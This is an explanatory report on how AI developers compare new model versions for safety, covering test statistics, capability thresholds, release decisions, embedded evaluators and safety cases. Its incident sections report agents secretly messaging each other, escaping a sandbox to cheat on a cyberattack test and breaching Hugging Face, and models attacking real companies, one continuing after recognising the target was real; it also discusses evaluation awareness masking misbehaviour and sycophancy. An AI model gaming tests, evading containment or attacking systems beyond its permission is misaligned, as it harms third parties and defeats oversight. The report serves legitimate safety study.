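Developers make three different claims about new versions, and each needs different evidence. The table applies these claims to the example above under three assumptions: the new version solves 82% of the tasks, a loss of up to two points is acceptable, and a capability threshold is set at 85%.

| Claim | What the results must show | 500 tasks | 2,000 tasks |
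|---|---|---|---|
| The new version is better | The whole interval for the difference is above zero | Not shown (starts at −0.8) | Shown (starts at +0.6) |
| It is not seriously worse | The whole interval for the difference is above −2 points | Shown | Shown |
| It is below the threshold | The whole interval for its own score is below 85% | Not shown (reaches 85.4%) | Shown (reaches 83.7%) |

The last claim is only about whether the new model is over the threshold, regardless of how much it improved on the old version. On a test of dangerous ability, a higher score is worse, so the tester wants to rule out a serious rise.

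A new version can be much worse than the last one even when a test finds no significant difference, a result often misread as "no difference". If the new version does better than the last one on three of 50 tasks and worse on five, the confidence interval for the change in its score runs from −15 to +7 points. That range includes zero, so the change is not statistically significant, but it also includes a severe regression. Developers can avoid the mistake by deciding before the test how large a loss they would accept, then running enough tasks to rule out a larger one.

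The opposite mistake is to treat every drop as real. If a developer compares two versions on 100 independent measures and nothing has really changed, two or three of the measures will show a statistically significant decline by chance. Retesting on new cases can separate these false alarms from real regressions.

The result also depends on which earlier model the new one is compared with. On Anthropic's test with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 had a rate of 3.1%, a large improvement on Mythos 5.1 and a larger one on Mythos 5, for which Help Net Security gives a rate of 39%. But Opus 5.5, released seven weeks before Mythos 5.2, had already reached 3.3%. The test can't detect a difference that small, because its margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points if each model ran about 1,800 scenarios once.

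### Opus 5.5 and its reference model

Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 below CB-2, its threshold for help with new biological or chemical weapons, largely because the model resembled Mythos 5.1. Judging a model this way takes much less expert labour, but similar average scores aren't enough to support the finding. If Mythos 5.1 lacked one crucial skill, and Opus 5.5 gained it but got worse at others, their averages could match even though Opus 5.5 was more dangerous. Anthropic partly addressed this by checking whether Opus 5.5 shared the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The finding would also repeat any mistake in the judgement about Mythos 5.1, which was only three weeks old.

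Anthropic had used similar reasoning all summer. In June, it noted that Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance the frontier set by its Opus and Mythos models. In July, it supported its finding of very low alignment risk for Claude Opus 5 by noting that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already rated very low risk. The argument is strongest for models like Sonnet 5 that are clearly weaker than one already assessed, since they are unlikely to have new dangerous abilities. Small differences could matter when a model is about as capable as the best one, so the argument is weaker there.

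A model and its reference can also differ in who has access to them. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only to vetted organisations, while anyone can use Opus 5.5. The two could therefore pose different risks even if they were equally capable, so comparing them can't replace testing the safeguards on Opus 5.5.

Comparing the new model with the last one is less conclusive for AI research. *Autonomy Threat Models*, part of hugobowne's summary of the Mythos Preview card, sets out a threshold with two parts, and the comparison helps assess only one of them, whether a model could replace the company's research staff. The other part is a dramatic speed-up, such as a doubling, in the whole company's pace, which can change even when the new model closely resembles the last one.

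### GPT-6.2 and a repair to its safeguards

OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol resisted jailbreaks less well than their predecessors, so it adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. This may not restore the lost resistance. A model that refuses more borderline requests gives attackers less to exploit, but it may be just as easy to jailbreak on requests it would normally refuse. It may also refuse more legitimate work. To measure these effects, testers would need to repeat the jailbreak tests with new attacks, then count refusals of harmless requests.

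On most alignment tests, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz argues that this should worry readers, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so an unchanged score may mean that alignment is getting worse. This is somewhat more plausible here because OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it misbehaves in 2% of all tests. If it recognises 60% of tests, it misbehaves in 5% of the others. If a later version recognises 80% and still misbehaves in 2% overall, it misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise, which is twice the earlier rate. Nobody has published figures that would show whether something like this happened with GPT-6.2, so the argument gives reason to doubt the comparison but doesn't show that the model behaves worse.

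GPT-6.2 Astra also reached OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement, despite a version number that suggests a modest update. Five tests informed that finding:

- finding out why real research experiments at OpenAI failed, from the code and logs
- writing a small program that runs faster on an OpenAI chip than a reference version
- reducing the time needed to train a small language model (NanoGPT)
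- improving an already trained model within a fixed budget of time and computing
- building models for machine-learning competitions

Mowshowitz calls the rise in the NanoGPT score a huge jump, and thinks it is typical of how quickly AI goes from being little help with a task to being very helpful. But the security company Irregular saw no improvement over GPT-6 Astra in cyberattacks, and Mowshowitz thinks the biology results show very little progress. A developer looking only at overall progress could have concluded that little had changed. Mowshowitz also wants OpenAI to investigate the scores that fell, since the company should have some idea why they did.

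### Mythos 5.2 in biology

Anthropic's exercise with biology and rare-earth experts gave one of the clearest differences between versions in any recent card. The graders' estimate of how long the work would take without the model was 79% higher for Mythos 5.2 than for Opus 5.5. But the estimate rests on graders' opinions of the reports, and different participants or graders could explain part of the rise. The margin of error is probably large because there were so few people on each task.

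Anthropic still placed the model below the CB-2 threshold. The model's feasibility scores remained low, and it misjudged which technical details mattered. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects that readers don't know what result would have changed it. He also doubts that the method would give warning of a version that overcomes the remaining weaknesses.

Anthropic could answer his first objection by setting a threshold for the exercise in advance. For example, it might decide that an average feasibility score of 6 out of 10 would count as strong evidence of CB-2. The number would be partly arbitrary, but the company would have to explain any decision to ignore it.

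### The dispute over faster AI research

Four days before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR published an assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had worked with the company from August 12 to October 29, with access to data on training and computing, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

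The main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* After allowing for other sources of uncertainty, METR put the likely range at 1.3 to 3.

In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic got almost the same figure but concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. Mowshowitz quotes the company's estimate as 1.88, with an interval of 1.62 to 2.28. Of 100 repeated fits to the data, 32 gave a factor of 2 or more. He argues that no one can rule out a doubling from those numbers.

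The table shows how the published position moved over about three months.

| Document | Date | Estimated speed-up | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, public version | August | Below 2 | Not reached |
| Opus 5.5 system card | September 22 | At least 1.5 | Not reached |
| METR's assessment | November 5 | 1.9 | METR thought an earlier crossing plausible |
| Mythos 5.2 system card | November 9 | 1.88 | Not reached |
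| Anthropic's revised share prospectus | November 10 | – | Reached, based on expected progress |

Mowshowitz gives the figure for Opus 5.5 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, along with about 1.7 for the Claude Haiku 5.5 card. METR's number is higher than Haiku's because it includes newer, unreleased models.

Much of the disagreement is about how the threshold is worded. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the version in force since July. To cross it, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed it.

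On observed progress alone, Anthropic's finding is defensible, because both central estimates and about two-thirds of the company's own fits are below 2. METR also attributes only roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If that share applies evenly to the increase, AI accounts for a factor of about 1.7 out of 1.9.

The finding is much harder to defend when judged by expected progress, because the estimates were rising and Anthropic already had a stronger model, code-named Model 4. METR's figure included this unreleased model. Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the earlier Model 3, and METR tested a version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR judged the version it tested to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to check, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's research.

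The day after the release, Anthropic revised the prospectus for its planned share sale to say it had determined that the company met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The card and the prospectus can both be right if the card is about Mythos 5.2 and the prospectus is about the whole company. If so, a model's release is an awkward time to check this threshold, because the company can cross it between releases or through a model it never sells.

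#### How strong the estimate is

There are several reasons to doubt the factor of 1.9. The index covers tasks with easily checked answers, and models may improve faster on these than they do in general. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look fast. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with OpenAI, which had been ahead on the original Epoch index. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

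Staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the strongest internal model. METR gave this very little weight because it came from informal polls and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Research also needs computing for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, doubling the overall pace of progress requires methods to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental computing matter equally, researchers must work four to nine times as fast, the squares of two and three. The staff's figure is therefore not absurd, but it doesn't independently confirm the estimate.

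Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster, and promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

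Outside access matters because private documents can contain more precise figures than public ones. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was a factor of just under two. It called a higher figure plausible, but thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

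METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's previous risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion on automated research, partly because the report relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey.

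### Two release decisions

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company described what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had done well in standard tests and in A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version and the developer compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, so it had no measurement to weigh against the good results.

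OpenAI released the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28, after the model had become noticeably more flattering and had endorsed users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. One of the changes had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI thought the problem might have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

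Adding more users to the A/B test would have made the comparison more precise but would not have revealed the regression, because the test measured how much people liked the answers. The expert testers had noticed something, but OpenAI gave their impressions less weight than the measurements. It later called that the wrong decision and said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to stop a release, even when the evidence is not numerical.

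OpenAI made the opposite decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was shelving a public release planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November.

The two cases differ in more than the outcome. By September 2026, OpenAI had tests for the behaviour in question, and its agents had already caused trouble outside the company (see the next section). A model that flatters users also does a different kind of harm from an agent that oversteps its permissions. But in both cases the result that mattered came from a test of behaviour and would not have shown up in a general measure of quality.

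### When a version needs full tests

No single rule determines when a developer must repeat its full set of tests. Company policies, the EU Code of Practice and state law each use words such as "significant" or "material", and mostly leave the developer to apply them.

Under Anthropic's policy, the company must discuss how a "significantly more capable" model affects its last risk report, as *Section 2* of hugobowne's summary explains. The October 2024 version of the policy was more exact. Under that version, Anthropic compared each new model with the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. It had to do another assessment if the new model had at least four times the effective compute (computing adjusted for better training methods), or if six months of further training and elicitation work had accumulated.

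OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, incremental updates with an unexpectedly large increase in capability, and changes in how people can use a model that make the old reports no longer apply. The condition for incremental updates is difficult to apply in practice because the company needs some testing to discover an unexpected increase. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a risk assessment at a new frontier model's first public release, and another when a later version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better.

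The EU Code goes into the most detail. A developer that has signed it must update its report on a model when something such as further training, new tools or more inference compute materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must complete the full risk assessment before offering the changed model in the EU. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at set points, such as after a certain amount of time or training.

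The Code also lets a developer skip outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have an acceptable level of risk, and the developer must know enough about how it works. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must see no new way for it to cause serious harm. Anthropic's argument about Opus 5.5 is similar, but the Code requires a separate comparison for each type of risk, so a good result in biology doesn't count toward the comparison for cyberattacks.

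Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The largest developers must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. They must also explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a change is substantial. The law doesn't set its own rule for deciding this or prescribe particular tests. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar.

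### Is GPT-5.4 Pro a new model?

These rules are hardest to apply when the developer changes how a model works on a task without changing the model itself. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026, but published a system card only for Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Parv Mahajan and a co-author argued that Pro was probably the best system in the world for several kinds of work relevant to catastrophic risk, yet OpenAI had published no safety tests of it.

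They had found the problem by accident. While testing another model, they ran a set of biology tests on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, which cost them $6,000. Pro did much better than they expected, and they found no public safety results to compare with theirs. For GPT-5.4 Pro, they cited OpenAI's own product benchmarks, where the model scored 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

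A commenter replied that Pro was probably the same model with software that runs several lines of reasoning and selects the best. OpenAI apparently thinks its tests of the underlying model already cover this. Anyone with access to the ordinary model could send it the same question many times and have another model choose an answer, so tests of the ordinary model should allow for that. Mahajan and his co-author accepted the correction, added it to their post, and acknowledged that others had made the same complaint about o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro.

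They still kept their recommendation, and OpenAI's practice partly supports them. For GPT-5, it tested the Pro version separately in biology, because the ordinary version was close to the High threshold and extra computing could raise its score. No one outside the company can tell whether it should have tested the Pro version of GPT-5.4 separately too, or did so without publishing the results.

OpenAI's argument works if the company tested the ordinary model with as much computing as Pro uses and an equally good way of choosing answers. Suppose the ordinary model solves a hard task 20% of the time. If Pro makes eight independent attempts and always recognises a correct one, it succeeds 83% of the time. Testing the ordinary model with a single attempt would badly understate Pro's success rate, as the experiments with larger token budgets suggest, but allowing it eight attempts with good selection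 would not.

The two critics objected to the missing evidence, though they thought it highly unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk, mainly because OpenAI's classifiers protect all its hosted models. They proposed that a team of one to three people outside the companies run a standard set of existing tests on every major model released without a substantial card. This would take relatively little labour, but the results would come only after the public had access.

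### When small changes add up

Much of the reasoning in this section is that a new version is safe enough because the last one was and the new one is only slightly different. This argument is reasonable for one step, but a developer who repeats it can end up with a model very different from the first one without any single step looking important.

Suppose each of five successive versions scores two percentage points higher than the one before on a set of 500 dangerous tasks, solving 30 that the previous version failed and failing 20 that it had solved. None of the five comparisons would find a significant increase, yet the score would have risen by 10 points, say from 60% to 70%. Comparing the fifth version directly with the original on the same 500 tasks would detect that rise, because the margin of error would be at most about ±6 points.

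A developer can catch gradual change by keeping a fixed reference point, such as the last fully assessed model or a numerical threshold. Anthropic's old rule on six months of accumulated training provided one. Anthropic had also described its recent progress as a one-time jump, but after comparing Mythos 5.2 with earlier results on its research index, it concluded that a lasting change in the rate of progress fitted the data better. Comparing Mythos 5.2 with Mythos 5.1 alone could not have distinguished the two explanations.

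Fixed references become less useful over time. ExploitBench can't measure further gains in cyberattack ability now that the best models score close to 100%. ExploitGym, another test, leaves more room for improvement, since Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of its 869 tasks, although some of the tasks have no solution. Better tools and larger token budgets also make old scores a poor baseline, so testers need to rerun the reference model under the new conditions. The developer therefore has to keep the old model available, and each release carries the cost of testing one more model.

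The same problem arises with written arguments. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic presented its case on alignment risk as a list of changes to an earlier case. The model's stronger covert abilities weakened some of the claims, but the company judged that the conclusions still held because they had more support than they needed. Mowshowitz finds the format convenient and probably unavoidable with such frequent releases, but he worries that it will let the company rely on old arguments for too long by excusing each small change in turn.

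Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 as very low in June and July, though higher for Sonnet 5 than for earlier Sonnet models. In November it gave Mythos 5.2 a higher rating, low. The change may be justified, since Mythos 5.2 is more capable. Readers would need to see the whole argument written out again, with all the weakened claims considered together, to judge whether the remaining support is enough.

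## What incidents show about when to test

Developers usually compare a new version with the last one shortly before release, when the model is already running inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind the most serious breach, so a test of release candidates would not have covered it.

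### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and July 13, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into its production systems and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, although some Sol agents also took part. OpenAI was running both models on the cyberattack test ExploitGym, with the usual safeguards turned off to measure their full ability.

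The agents were trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they left messages on an internal server that supplies software packages, used previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet, and looked for solutions. Most already had the answer but believed that the grading program also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

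This behaviour had begun two months earlier, in training. An agent left the first message on May 12. By May 26, agents had reached the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this around then. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity crashed the server on July 4. OpenAI then blocked the flaws it had found and resumed the tests on July 7, but the agents were online again the next day.

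Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. Three days later, an alert about unusual credential use inside OpenAI led to an investigation, and on July 20 the company connected its own agents to the breach. OpenAI had monitored the chain of thought in many of its training runs, but it did not run those monitors on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

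OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs, and by July 25 it had halted all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as Sol during training or testing. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

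### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Six runs, the earliest from April, had led to break-ins at three organisations. All six involved test environments from the security company Irregular. Anthropic had written in its instructions that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models had their normal safety training but not the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its products.

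The models were doing capture-the-flag tasks against fictional companies, and they reacted differently to signs that they had reached a real system.

| Model | What it did | Reaction to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one, and reached a database of production data | Recognised that the system was real and carried on |
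| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials it had taken from one of them | Considered the possibility, then decided it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents rather than a controlled comparison. The company stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day the review began, and notified Irregular and the three organisations on July 27. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed the break-in. Anthropic has since promised to monitor test transcripts more closely and to check the companies that supply its test environments more strictly.

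### Faults in the model and faults in the test

Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The network was open, and the models treated the information in their instructions as true. OpenAI had tried to seal its environment, but its agents broke out. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for security professionals, argues against treating the two companies' incidents as one kind of failure.

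The test setup and the model's behavior both contributed to each case. OpenAI gave its agents tasks that might have had no solution and ran them without the monitoring it used elsewhere. In a later experiment, it found that giving a model ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. At Anthropic, closing the network would have prevented all three breaches but would not have changed Opus 4.7's willingness to continue attacking a system it had identified as real.

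Testers can look for these faults at different times. They can check whether an environment is connected to the internet before they put any model in it. To learn whether a model will keep attacking a real company, they need the model or at least an early checkpoint of it.

Mythos 5 behaved worse when it mistook the real internet for a test, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better when they recognise a test. It made this mistake partly because it thought the date on the systems, 2026, proved that someone had staged them. Making a model more suspicious of its surroundings could therefore be dangerous in itself.

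### Whether earlier tests would have helped

Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests of the final checkpoint come too late, because a model can do harm during training or internal deployment. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had already said in July, in remarks quoted by Axios, that public release was no longer the important barrier, since a clever misaligned model would cause harm in training or internal tests.

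Proposals to test earlier predate the incidents. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR accepts that testing before release can prevent many harms, but calls for earlier tests and better forecasts of a model's abilities before training, because models pose risks while they are still inside the company. AISI has suggested testing at intervals, for example whenever a model in training overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks.

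The Hugging Face breach strongly supports the argument about timing. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. A review of checkpoints in June might have caught this. But the company already had warnings that it didn't act on, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. The breach came more than six weeks after the first sightings in May and two weeks after the alert on June 27. OpenAI might not have acted on another test result either, unless someone had the authority to stop the run and a clear rule for stopping it.

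Running ExploitGym earlier could also have caused the same damage sooner, since the test itself gave the agents a reason to attack. Apollo's point about timing therefore applies to containment and monitoring as much as to tests. The developer needs these safeguards in place before it gives a capable model difficult tasks, including tests of how dangerous it is.

Anthropic's incidents support the argument less directly. Some of these models caused harm before anyone outside the company was using them, but checking the network would have prevented it at any stage. Testers could have checked for Opus 4.7's particular fault in a sealed environment by planting signs that a target was real and watching whether the model stopped. However, a model that suspected a test might have ignored the signs.

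None of these incidents involved a model with a long-term plan of its own. Anthropic found no evidence of such a plan in the six runs, and OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat to pursue goals beyond the task at hand. The breaches show that models can do harm before release, but they aren't examples of the deliberate deception that most concerns Apollo.

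Late tests can still protect the public, as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests, but they do less to protect the developer and anyone whose systems its agents can reach. New models can also behave in ways that were hard to predict from older ones. OpenAI describes a long-running model that spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox so it could upload its work, where earlier models had given up.

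### Why incidents don't give a success rate

One well-documented breach proves that a kind of failure is possible, but a list of incidents can't show how often testing works. If a tester finds a dangerous behavior and the developer removes it, there is no incident to report, so the list omits most of testing's successes. It also omits the failures that nobody has found. Anthropic found its three incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

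Six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is not a useful failure rate, because most of those runs may have taken place in properly sealed environments, where the same failure could not have happened. To estimate how often a model attacks real systems when it can, a tester would need to know how many runs had an open network and a real target within reach. The review may also have missed some break-ins.

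The incidents aren't all independent either. OpenAI disclosed a further case in which a model in one of Irregular's environments attacked a real website, again because the fictional target's name matched a real one. SC Media reports that Irregular traced its customers' cases to the same issue in a single scenario, so disclosures from two companies can reflect one mistake by a shared supplier. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler judges in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that the two July disclosures show the risk is real but don't establish a pattern across the industry.

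The total may be much higher. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. This is an allegation, and even a confirmed count of 80 would be hard to interpret without the number of runs.

### Embedded evaluators

An outsider who receives a finished model for ten days can't see what happened in training. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, the evaluators would observe training, talk to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and uses its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

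Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's products. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would bring their own funding.

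OpenAI had tried a small version that summer. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring from July 21 to August 11, with access to code, documents and some technical staff. They found several weaknesses, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that OpenAI received 61 pages while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose what it had removed.

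On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. The table lists each organisation's task and access, based on the assessors' announcements and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Access |
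|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
| Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings | Help monitor and debug training runs | Researchers embedded at OpenAI |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed; a further test of its monitors is planned | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
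| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only |

These terms go well beyond what outside testers usually get, particularly in the access to training records. Mowshowitz welcomes them but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise says that the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a record of its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

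Apollo's access is limited to particular claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. This is an important difference from being an employee, who can choose whom to ask about a strange result. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it might be unfavourable.

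The other dispute is over publication. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, and Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that, in return, Apollo may explain publicly how such limits affected its work. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An internal-only model drove the Hugging Face breach, so Transluce could find a similar problem and be unable to tell the public, though it would still give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

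The scope of an investigation can matter as much as the investigators' access. For the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates cover the attack but leave out the agents' behaviour in training and the missed warnings in May and June, which are the most relevant evidence on when OpenAI should have tested.

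Developers have a legitimate reason for some of these restrictions, since evaluators could carry secrets to a competitor. Apollo Research has proposed that a trusted outsider could review sensitive training records and report only the conclusion. This would protect the secrets, but readers would have to trust a judgement they can't check. The arrangement also works better if evaluators don't depend on the developer for future access.

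Staff may also be unsure what they can say. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, an embedded evaluator will learn less if employees are afraid to talk.

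### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counts training as part of development. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed using safety cases before large training runs.

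Apollo's work at OpenAI shows what the parts of such an argument might look like. It will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward models for undermining their developer's control.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not get models to try it.
- Models have not tried it during internal use.
- If a model did reason about doing so, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

The other claims depend on the claim about detection. Finding no attempts in months of internal use is reassuring only if the monitors would have caught one, and they might have missed it if the model could hide its reasoning. Setting out the argument this way helps evaluators see that the detection claim is the first one to test.

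A safety case written before training has to rely on predictions, because the model doesn't exist yet. Developers can use evidence from earlier models and commit to stopping at certain checkpoints if new results contradict the argument. They can also describe the containment and monitoring in detail, since those should already exist.

OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox from which its agents escaped, but nobody knew about its flaws. A safety case written in April 2026 could therefore have cited that work in good faith and still been wrong. It would have been more useful if it had also stated what OpenAI would do when an agent reached the internet. The first sighting in May would then have contradicted a stated assumption, which is harder to dismiss than an odd event in a log. A developer might still keep adjusting its argument to fit each surprise.

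### Waiting before internal use

The blog post *Beware delaying public deployment* mentions that Anthropic held back Claude Mythos for months and that US export controls delayed the public release of Claude Fable. It warns against delaying public release unless the developer also delays development and internal deployment. Otherwise, the company can keep using a powerful model for its own research while outsiders cannot examine it.

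A proposal from November 2026 would add a fixed waiting period before internal deployment, starting at 10 days, with some exceptions. A fixed period is easy to check and gives testers time that a manager in a hurry can't cut. But 10 calendar days contain at most eight working days, well short of the 20 that two published standards recommend.

A 10-day waiting period starting on July 7, when OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests, would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. The breach would have happened during the wait, because the agents were taking the kind of test that a waiting period is for. The period would have ended on July 17, two days before the alert that led OpenAI to its agents. A wait would be more useful if the developer could end it only after someone had read the test records and settled any open alerts.

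Exceptions are hard to design. A developer may need a new model immediately to fix a security flaw, and safety researchers need to run it to study it. If minor updates are exempt, small changes could again add up to a large one. If training is exempt, the rule would not cover the stage when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet.

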